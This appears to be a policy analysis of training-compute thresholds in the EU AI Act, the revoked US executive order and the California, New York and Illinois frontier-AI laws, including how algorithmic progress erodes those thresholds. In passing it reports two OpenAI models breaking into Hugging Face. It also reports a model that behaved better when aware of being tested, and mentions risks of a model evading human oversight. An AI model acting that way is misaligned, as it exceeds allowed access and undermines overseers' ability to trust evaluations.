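Several provisions keep research outside the Act. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and ...". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on a model or system before it is placed on the market or put into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

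None of these plainly covers a company that has finished a model and uses it every day without releasing it. Recital 97 comes closest, but two of its sentences are hard to reconcile. One treats a model as on the market once its provider has built it into its own AI system and put that system into service. The Act defines putting into service to include supply for the provider's "own use in the Union". Under the other sentence, the duties should "in any case" not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential for supplying a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.

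The guidelines state the second sentence in reverse. They count internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. A developer that used the unreleased example model to screen job applicants in Dublin would therefore be covered, but one that used it only to summarise meetings would not. The hard case is a model that writes code and runs experiments for the next model. If the staff could do the same work more slowly without it, the company can argue that it isn't essential. That argument becomes less convincing as the model does more of the research behind a product the company sells.

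Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, argues for wide coverage of internal deployment but accepts that the question is open. Staff can do little with a model until the company connects it to tools, data and computers, which makes it part of an AI system. The model is then on the market under the first sentence of Recital 97. Pistillo adds that, on the opposite reading, the Act would oddly apply to internal systems built on weak, specialised models but not to those built on the most capable general-purpose ones.

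This argument is reasonable, but the words "in any case" seem to have been written for exactly this situation, and they limit how far it can go. They don't settle the matter, because a recital can guide the reading of an article but not override it. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, takes a narrower view. It concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market and doesn't cover research and development before that.

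A company might argue that its internal use of a model is scientific research, which Article 2(6) exempts. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, because it requires research to be the "sole purpose" of both developing and using the model, and a recital distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. To clarify the distinction, Pistillo turns to the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model deliberately trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception would be exempt, but a model that improves the company's next product would not. The analogy is only suggestive. A company would surely cite the EU's data protection law instead, which defines "scientific research" broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded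 work.

For most leading developers, geography matters more than any of this. If an American laboratory's staff use an unreleased model in California and nobody in the EU uses the model or its output, even Pistillo's wide reading doesn't cover that use. The laboratory would have duties at that stage only if it intended to bring the model to the EU later.

### Early notice and the exemption for development

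Article 52 can require notice before training starts, but under Article 2(8) the Act doesn't apply to development before release. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads Article 2(8) as covering the whole period before any deployment, internal or external, including pre-training and post-training. Taken literally, that would exempt the activity the developer has to report.

The Commission resolves the conflict by looking at the provider's purpose. In its guidelines, it expects notice from a provider that is training, or planning to train, a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market". For such a model, the lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and the duty to assess and reduce risks applies from then on. According to the legal publisher LexisNexis, the Commission also accepts in a question-and-answer paper that some duties, including notification,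 relate to the development phase. Pistillo also separates the question of whether the Act covers a model from how early the duties for a covered model begin.

A court would probably agree, because otherwise the requirement to notify when it "becomes known" that a model will pass the threshold would have very little effect. But the early duty then depends on the company's intentions. If two laboratories trained identical models, only the one that planned to sell in Europe would have to notify. A laboratory that honestly had no such plan could use its model internally for a year and then change its mind.

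The Commission also learns little from early notice about what a model goes on to do. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

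### A fixed line and a growing number of models

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in certain regulated products, but did not change the trigger for general-purpose models. The consolidated text of 27 July keeps the 10^25 FLOP figure and marks no change to Articles 51 or 52. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the market condition in Article 2 also remains.

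The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It doesn't appear to have used this power yet. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and work on the systemic-risk criteria among the tasks that could wait. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

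The pressure comes from the number of models above the threshold. Epoch AI's list has 33 models with an estimated 10^25 operations or more, and another 22 that it could not rule out. The list stops around the middle of 2025, so the number is now higher. The list also includes models regardless of whether anyone has offered them in the EU. For example, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training when Epoch estimated its training compute at 5.2 × 10^25 operations.

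The estimates are rough. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision. It inferred many of the others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. Officials can demand the real numbers from a provider, but outsiders checking whether a company should have notified have to rely on estimates this rough.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A threshold ten times higher would have left far fewer models on Epoch's list. Of the models for which Epoch gives a figure, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

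## The American triggers: 10^26 operations and the size of the developer

The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois have put the same number into their own laws. They combine it with a second test, the developer's annual revenue.

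### Executive Order 14110

The order covered many subjects, including privacy and the government's own use of AI, but its reporting requirements for AI developers concerned "dual-use foundation models". According to the Federal Register (2023), this meant a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Examples of such tasks were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against such uses still met the definition.

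Like the EU's legal test, this was a test of capability, and a company can't apply it with any confidence to a model it hasn't trained yet. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions, and it included provisional ones for the meantime:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
- a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
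- a computing cluster in a single data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for training AI.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. By the standard estimate, a protein model with 5 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations, so its developer would have had to report it. In the EU the same model would be exempt. The order gave no reason for the lower figure, but models in biology are usually much smaller than chatbots, and a model might help design a pathogen without being able to write text. The duty to report concerned models trained on "broad data", which hardly describes a collection of proteins. But the provisional conditions applied to "any model", so the drafters presumably meant to include specialised biological ones.

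The cluster threshold was a speed of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, just under 12 days. It would need about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips at their peak speed, five times as many as in the example model's cluster. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its location and computing power, even a company that only rented out the chips. The government could therefore find out where very large training runs were possible before anyone had started one.

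Model developers also had to report early, since the order applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a qualifying model and required reports on "ongoing or planned activities". Companies had to describe how they protected the training process and the model's parameters, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. These duties applied whether or not a company meant to release the model, with no minimum revenue and no exemption for research or internal use. The threshold therefore depended more purely on compute than any now in force in the EU or the American states.

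The example model, at 2.4 × 10^25 operations, would have stayed outside the order. Suppose its developer now plans a successor with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The developer would have had to report the successor while it was still a plan.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The Commerce Department began with a compulsory survey of AI companies in January 2024. On 11 September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). American companies, and anyone else located in the United States, would have to notify the department every quarter if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The six-month limit made the definition of "planned" more precise. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would include plans up to 15 October. The department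 would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

The proposal also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, the same convention that produces the factor of six in the standard estimate. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But the trigger was a single "training run" above 10^26, and the proposal did not specify whether to add successive runs together. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could have argued that neither run crossed the threshold.

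For clusters, the department dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, which a company could have avoided by splitting them between two sites. It also raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits a second and left biological models to a separate survey.

The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It said the compute threshold was higher than the amount used to train all or virtually all models then in use. The burden was small, at an estimated 5,000 hours of work a year for all the new respondents together. This use of a threshold is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend, which is to use compute, a crude measure, only to decide which companies to question.

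The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information on whether American industry can support national defence. Much of the department's justification therefore concerned whether military suppliers could obtain reliable AI models. But the department also cited the risk that foreign adversaries would use such models to develop weapons.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department doesn't appear to have finalized the rule. Congress has not enacted a replacement, although several bills are pending. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes another rule, from the last days of the Biden administration, that restricted the export of the weights of models trained with compute above a threshold. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

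### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature passed its own bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It used the federal figure of 10^26 operations, but applied only to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million at market prices.

At first the two conditions would have covered mostly the same models. An H100 running at half its peak speed needs about 56 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs $112 million. If the price fell to $1, the same run would cost $56 million and the bill would no longer cover the model. A cost condition therefore raises the compute threshold automatically as computation gets cheaper. This protects smaller companies, but a lower training cost doesn't make a model less dangerous.

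Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law*, he was concerned that it was too restrictive and might hinder innovation. In his veto message, Newsom also argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting.

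Newsom then set up the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which was based on the report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as much narrower than its predecessor. According to LexBlog, the bill dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, the rigid testing and auditing rules, and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

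SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold, so it does not address the small, specialised models that Newsom raised in his veto. The biggest change was to companies' duties. If the law mainly requires a company to publish and follow its own safety plans, covering a harmless model imposes less of a burden than it would have under SB 1047.

### How SB 53 defines its terms

To fall under SB 53, a model must first be a foundation model, which the bill defines as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A weather model or a protein model doesn't qualify, and California has no equivalent of the federal order's lower threshold for biological models.

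Under SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model that takes 9 × 10^25 operations to pre-train and another 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model, which settles the question the Commerce Department had left open. SB 53 doesn't mention the generation of synthetic data, which the EU expressly counts, so a developer may have to keep two totals for the same model.

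SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. The law therefore covers the developer of the successor model from the first day of training, when the training run has used almost no compute. That is months before the model could reach the public, though later than under the federal order, which also covered plans. A company that has trained a frontier model remains a frontier developer, since the definition has no end date.

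It is less clear whether the half-trained successor is a frontier model, because a frontier model is defined as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The definition of a frontier developer seems to imply that it is, since otherwise nobody could initiate the training of a frontier model. That reading is also more sensible, because thieves could take the parameters before training ends.

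The condition on the developer's own use of compute matters when one company builds on another's model. Suppose the successor's developer publishes the parameters and a small firm fine-tunes them with 10^22 operations. The firm doesn't become a frontier developer, because it has not used 10^26 operations itself. Now suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25. The total exceeds the threshold, but neither company has used that much compute. On a literal reading, the result is a frontier model with no frontier developer, so nobody has any duties for it. A court might try to avoid this outcome, but it would find little support in the wording.

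A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include a parent company, so a research laboratory owned by a technology giant qualifies even if it earns nothing. An independent start-up that has no product and pays for its training with investors' money would not qualify. If well funded, it could still afford the computing for the successor, which would cost about $135 million at $2 per chip-hour.

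The revenue test partly ties regulation back to the market, which a compute threshold is meant to avoid. It exempts small companies from SB 53's heavier duties, as intended, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory that has little revenue because it uses a powerful model only internally.

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objected that the California and New York bills focused on large developers and ignored both models from smaller ones and changes that other companies might make to a model. CCIA opposed both bills, so it was not asking for wider coverage, but it was right about the omission. The California Legislature acknowledged in the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this may require another law.

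In California, unlike in the EU, a developer can't exempt a model trained with more than 10^26 operations by arguing that it is harmless, and the state can't designate a dangerous model below that threshold for regulation.

### Which duties apply before release

Most of SB 53's requirements apply only when both the compute and revenue thresholds are met, as the Carnegie Endowment points out. The main duties divide as follows:

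| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Before and after release |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Publish a basic transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers | By the time of deployment |
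| Add summaries of risk assessments to that report | Large frontier developers | By the time of deployment |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, before or after release |

To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so supplying one business customer is enough. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. A company can therefore let outside experts test the successor without publishing a transparency report. China's Interim Measures are unclear about such testing.

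The framework covers internal use. In it, a large frontier developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also explain how it protects unreleased parameters from theft, including by its own staff, and how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from internal use, such as a model getting around human oversight.

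These duties leave a lot to the developer. SB 53 doesn't define "extensively", so a company has to decide whether daily use by 50 engineers counts. The company also writes the framework it must obey, and it can propose its own schedule for the summaries. The summaries go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. The state can still learn about risks from a model that nobody outside the company has used, which it couldn't do under a public-service trigger.

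Unlike the federal order, SB 53 doesn't require a developer to give notice that it is about to train a frontier model. The state receives the first summary only after the developer has assessed the risks of using such a model internally.

### A covered developer with uncovered models

Under SB 53, the framework, transparency reports, incident reports and summaries on internal use cover only a company's "frontier models", not all of its models. A company that is a large frontier developer because of one model above 10^26 operations can have dozens of others below that threshold for which it has none of these duties.

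Even after reinforcement learning, the example model's total is only about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, so it is not a frontier model under SB 53. If it is the largest model its developer has trained, the law doesn't apply to the developer. But the EU presumes that the same model carries systemic risk if the developer places it on the market there.

Now suppose the developer has revenue of $2 billion. As soon as it starts training the successor, it becomes a large frontier developer and must have a framework for that model. It can still release the example model without a transparency report and use it internally without assessing the risk, even if the example model is better at hacking than the half-trained successor. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require companies to report incidents involving smaller foundation models.

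The whistleblower protections concern dangers from the developer's "activities", but only those that result from a "catastrophic risk", and the definition of that term also requires a frontier model. An engineer who warned the authorities only about the example model would therefore have to rely on other laws for protection.

Ball and Ramakrishnan noted that a model-based trigger can carry duties covering the whole company, but few of SB 53's duties extend that far. A developer may well apply one safety plan to all its models because that is simpler, but SB 53 lets it exclude the smaller ones.

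### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have adopted California's definitions almost word for word. Both set thresholds of 10^26 operations, counting later training, and $500 million in annual revenue. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally broader. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that passed the legislature in June 2025, required compute costs of more than $100 million as well as 10^26 operations. It also covered smaller models distilled from such a model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. It defined a "large developer" as one that had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A start-up that had spent that much would have qualified even if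 it had no revenue.

The original act also defined "deploy" to include the developer's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. A company would have needed a safety protocol and appropriate safeguards before its staff used an unreleased frontier model to write ordinary software. No other American law discussed here has made internal use trigger duties so directly.

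Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but had already agreed on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her explanation that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced the cost tests with California's revenue test, removed the rule on distilled models and limited "deploy" to third parties. The act still covers internal use, but now does so as California does, through the framework and the regular summaries.

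The New York and California laws still differ in scope. New York's amended act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state" (New York State Senate, 2026). It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research, along with Empire AI, a research consortium. California has no such exemption, although few universities could afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

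Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The definitions in the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, match California's except in small details. One difference is that giving outsiders access mainly for research, and not only for development or evaluation, doesn't count as deploying the model. The framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

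Both states add a registration duty that California lacks. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. A company that trains the successor in Chicago must therefore register even if it keeps the model in-house. The statement identifies only the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, and includes nothing about the models.

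Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard, because leading developers will operate in these states. A common standard makes compliance easier, but it also leaves the same gaps in each state. In all three states, a start-up without revenue escapes the heavier duties, and a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model.

### The yearly review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year. Its first recommendations to the legislature are due by 1 January 2027. The review has no end date. The State of California's *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of required reports, gives due dates up to 2039.

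The department has to consider whether the definitions still single out models and developers at the frontier, and whether the revenue test still identifies "well-resourced" developers. It can recommend a higher number if many ordinary models pass 10^26 operations, or a lower number or a different measure if the most advanced models need fewer.

There is already some pressure to change the legal definitions. Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the American and EU definitions have no strong technical basis, and notes that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 when Biden adopted that threshold. She cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test will exempt many of their developers from the heavier duties, but the models will still meet the definition.

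SB 53 also directs the department to prefer definitions that let developers tell before training or deployment whether they are covered, using a simple test whose result outsiders can verify. The department must consider thresholds used elsewhere and align with any federal definition as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

Training compute does well on the first two criteria but is hard to verify. Tests of dangerous capabilities come too late for a developer to learn before training whether it is covered. The criteria therefore support keeping compute in some form, perhaps with another measure added.

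The department can only make recommendations, and any change to California's definitions needs a new law. The European Commission, by contrast, can change the EU's figure itself. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, still lists which companies to cover as one of the design decisions facing the state.

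## How well training compute tracks dangerous capability

The EU and the American states count operations because they expect the total to show which models could do serious harm. Heim and Koessler set out the reasoning in detail. It depends on three claims:

- more training compute tends to make a model more capable
- a model has to be very capable to cause the gravest harms
- a developer can calculate training compute before the model exists.

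### The case for counting operations

The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, which are patterns researchers have found across many training runs. If a developer uses more compute with the same methods, the model makes smaller errors when it predicts text it hasn't seen. Researchers call the size of those errors the loss, and models with a lower loss usually do better on practical tasks.

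*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in test results. It merged 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. Each tenfold increase in compute added roughly the same amount, about 0.39 units on the paper's average estimate. That is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. The EU and California thresholds differ by a factor of ten, so models trained at each threshold with the same methods would clearly differ in ability.

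The claim that more capable models can do more harm is mostly common sense. A model that can't write working code can't automate a cyberattack. Heim and Koessler add that people use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so failures do more damage. But they point out that risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether defenders have equally good tools, and how well institutions cope with an attack.

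More compute may even make a model safer in some respects. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models for misbehaviour, where lower scores are better, the score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest pre-trained base, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has the strongest. These figures come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the company's data by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The evidence is weak because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. Still, a compute threshold is better suited to catching a model's capabilities than its inclinations.

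Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but they accept that none of these correlations is perfect. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, though on some of those tasks performance improved again with still larger models. On other tasks, ability seemed to jump suddenly while the loss improved only gradually.

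Heim and Koessler still defend training compute as a regulatory threshold because it is practical. A developer can estimate it from the training plan, and companies that rent out chips can check how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model's design. It is also hard to game, since a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a worse model, whereas it might lower its score on a particular benchmark without making the product much worse. Compute thresholds also leave out most small companies and universities because training at that scale is expensive. On optimistic assumptions about chip prices, Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and 10^25 about $7 million.

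A compute threshold used as a first filter can flag harmless models, because a closer review will clear them, but it must not miss many dangerous ones, because nobody has to review a model below the threshold. The approach therefore depends on dangerous models needing a lot of compute.

### The same capability needs less compute each year

In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether compute was a good proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that her critique lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They agreed that better algorithms would weaken the link between compute and risk, but expected this to happen gradually.

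*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition halved every 16 or 17 months. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes about four and a half years, which is slow enough for ordinary legislation to keep up.

Language models seem to have improved much faster. To measure this, Ho and colleagues separated the effect of compute from that of better methods:

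capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from adding compute while the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta varied model size within each family but kept the training recipe the same. Across the three families, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach the same capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

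If a capability needs 10^26 operations today and that requirement falls sixfold each year, it will need 10^25 after ln 10 / ln 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. After about ten months, a developer could use newer methods and the example model's 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train a model as capable as one that needs more than four times as much compute now.

The estimate is very uncertain because the three families give different values of k:

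| Source of k | Yearly reduction in compute | From 10^26 to 10^25 | From 10^26 to 2.4 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 4-fold | 20 months | 12 months |
| LLaMA | 5-fold | 17 months | 11 months |
| Average of the three | 6-fold | 15 months | 10 months |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20-fold | 9 months | 6 months |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. With statistical error included, the estimated improvement ranges from none to 50-fold a year. They also had to assume that methods improve equally fast for small and large training runs, which they lacked the data to test.

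Sixfold may be too low for 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined losses that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. Since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. Better algorithms could explain this, but so could better data or larger training runs. Capability scores have not sped up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, so a given improvement in loss doesn't always bring the same gain in ability.

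The American threshold of 10^26 operations dates from October 2023. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, what took 10^26 operations then takes about 4 × 10^23 now. If it falls by a factor of four, the figure is about 1.4 × 10^24, which is still less than the total training compute of Qwen3-8B, a model with only 8 billion parameters. Both figures come from extending a rough estimate over three years, so they indicate only the scale of the change.

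A threshold can lose most of its original meaning in this way without doing any harm. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. By the formula above, training it with 10^26 would have produced a model about as good as the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which few people would now call a grave danger. In effect, the executive order left a margin, and whether its threshold is still useful depends on whether the models people worry about today also fall below it.

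The number of models above a fixed threshold keeps growing. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. As budgets rise, more unexceptional models cross the threshold, while better methods allow more capable models to stay below it, so both errors can get worse at the same time.

### Reinforcement learning

The EU and California include reinforcement learning in their compute totals and weight each operation the same as one in pre-training. That would be reasonable if the two kinds of training added about the same capability per operation.

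The pre-training losses of OpenAI's models make this doubtful. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it measures only what a model learned in pre-training. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902. But on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149. Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

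GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876, clearly better than o3's, but a capability score of only 137. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.5. Radar Digital notes that companies measure loss on different data and that the capability tests used different settings, so comparisons between companies are unreliable. Comparisons within one company, like the two above, are less affected.

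On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, o3 at its highest effort setting is 0.74 units above GPT-4o. With their average value of k, a developer that only added compute would need about 80 times as much for the same gain. Their three values of k put the multiple between 40 and almost 500. The developer of o3 can hardly have used 80 times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training GPT-4o, so total training compute must understate the difference between the two models.

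Heim and Koessler recognized in 2024 that post-training that uses little compute could have large effects. They cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. For the example model, even a 5-fold increase would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over California's threshold. They proposed leaving post-training out of the count and allowing for it when choosing the threshold. That works if post-training improves every model by about the same factor, but less well if one company is much better at it than another or if the factor grows every year.

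The pace of progress fits this account. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. However, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before that release, so reinforcement learning may not be the whole explanation, although a date estimated from so few models could easily be off by several months.

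### Computation at the time of use

Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does after training. The example model performs about 4 × 10^11 operations to produce a token, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 operations. If the model first reasons for 100,000 tokens, it uses about 200 times as many. If a user runs that process 1,000 times and keeps the best answer, the total reaches 4 × 10^19 operations. The model's training compute is 2.4 × 10^25 operations in every case.

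Extra work of this kind can improve the result considerably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts it among the main sources of recent progress, and Ho and colleagues warn that benchmark scores often depend heavily on it. Their list of scores therefore gives the setting as well as the model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking. Because a model's capability varies with the setting, testing it with short answers may miss what it could do for a patient attacker with a large budget.

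The EU's rules count the operations that generate a model's answers as training compute if a developer trains a model on those answers, but not if a customer uses the same answers to find flaws in a rival's software.

Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures measure supply and don't show how much more capable the agents became. But they mean that a law based only on training compute doesn't account for a growing share of what AI can accomplish.

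Running at a tenth of their peak speed, the 20,000 chips in the example model's own cluster could support roughly 100,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. A lone criminal with a stolen copy and a few rented chips could run far fewer, so the danger depends partly on who has the hardware. The revoked federal order partly accounted for this by requiring companies to report very large clusters, whether or not they used them for training.

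### Equal compute, different skills

Two models with the same training compute can be good at different things. Ho and colleagues used a model's general capability to predict its score on individual benchmarks. The predictions were good on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a test of software engineering, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a test involving images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers take this as weak evidence that companies optimise for different skills.

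For a regulator concerned about cyberattacks, the score on the coding test matters much more than the average. A model trained heavily on code and security reports will be better at hacking than one trained with the same number of operations on novels and news in 50 languages. A developer can also leave material on dangerous viruses out of the training data, which makes the model less useful to a would-be bioterrorist without requiring more compute.

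All the evidence on compute and capability relies on benchmarks that lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They don't directly test whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen or could get around its developer's controls. General ability probably helps with both, but the strength of that link is much less certain than the neat relation between compute and loss might suggest.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

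On 4 December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote this in a post about ways to pace AI development. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, said the same on social media, adding that many of the models had used considerably less and that people often overestimate the compute behind Claude. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, cites a later clarification by McCandlish that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training.

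Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has been so fast that it now accounts for most of the growth in capability. According to 机器之心, the post also predicts that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need vast amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The training compute of any one model therefore no longer indicates how much computing power a company at the frontier may need.

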